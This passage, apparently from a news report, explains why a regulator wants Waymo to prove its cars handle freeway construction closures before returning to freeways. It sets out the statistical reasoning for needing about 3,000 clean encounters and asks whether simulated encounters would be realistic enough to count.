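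Potter reports that before Waymo's cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The 271 million miles don't provide that proof, because so few of them involved a closed freeway lane. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without entering one. Its simulator could produce that many quickly, but they would count as evidence only if the simulated cones, lights and lane layouts resembled the ones that road crews set up.
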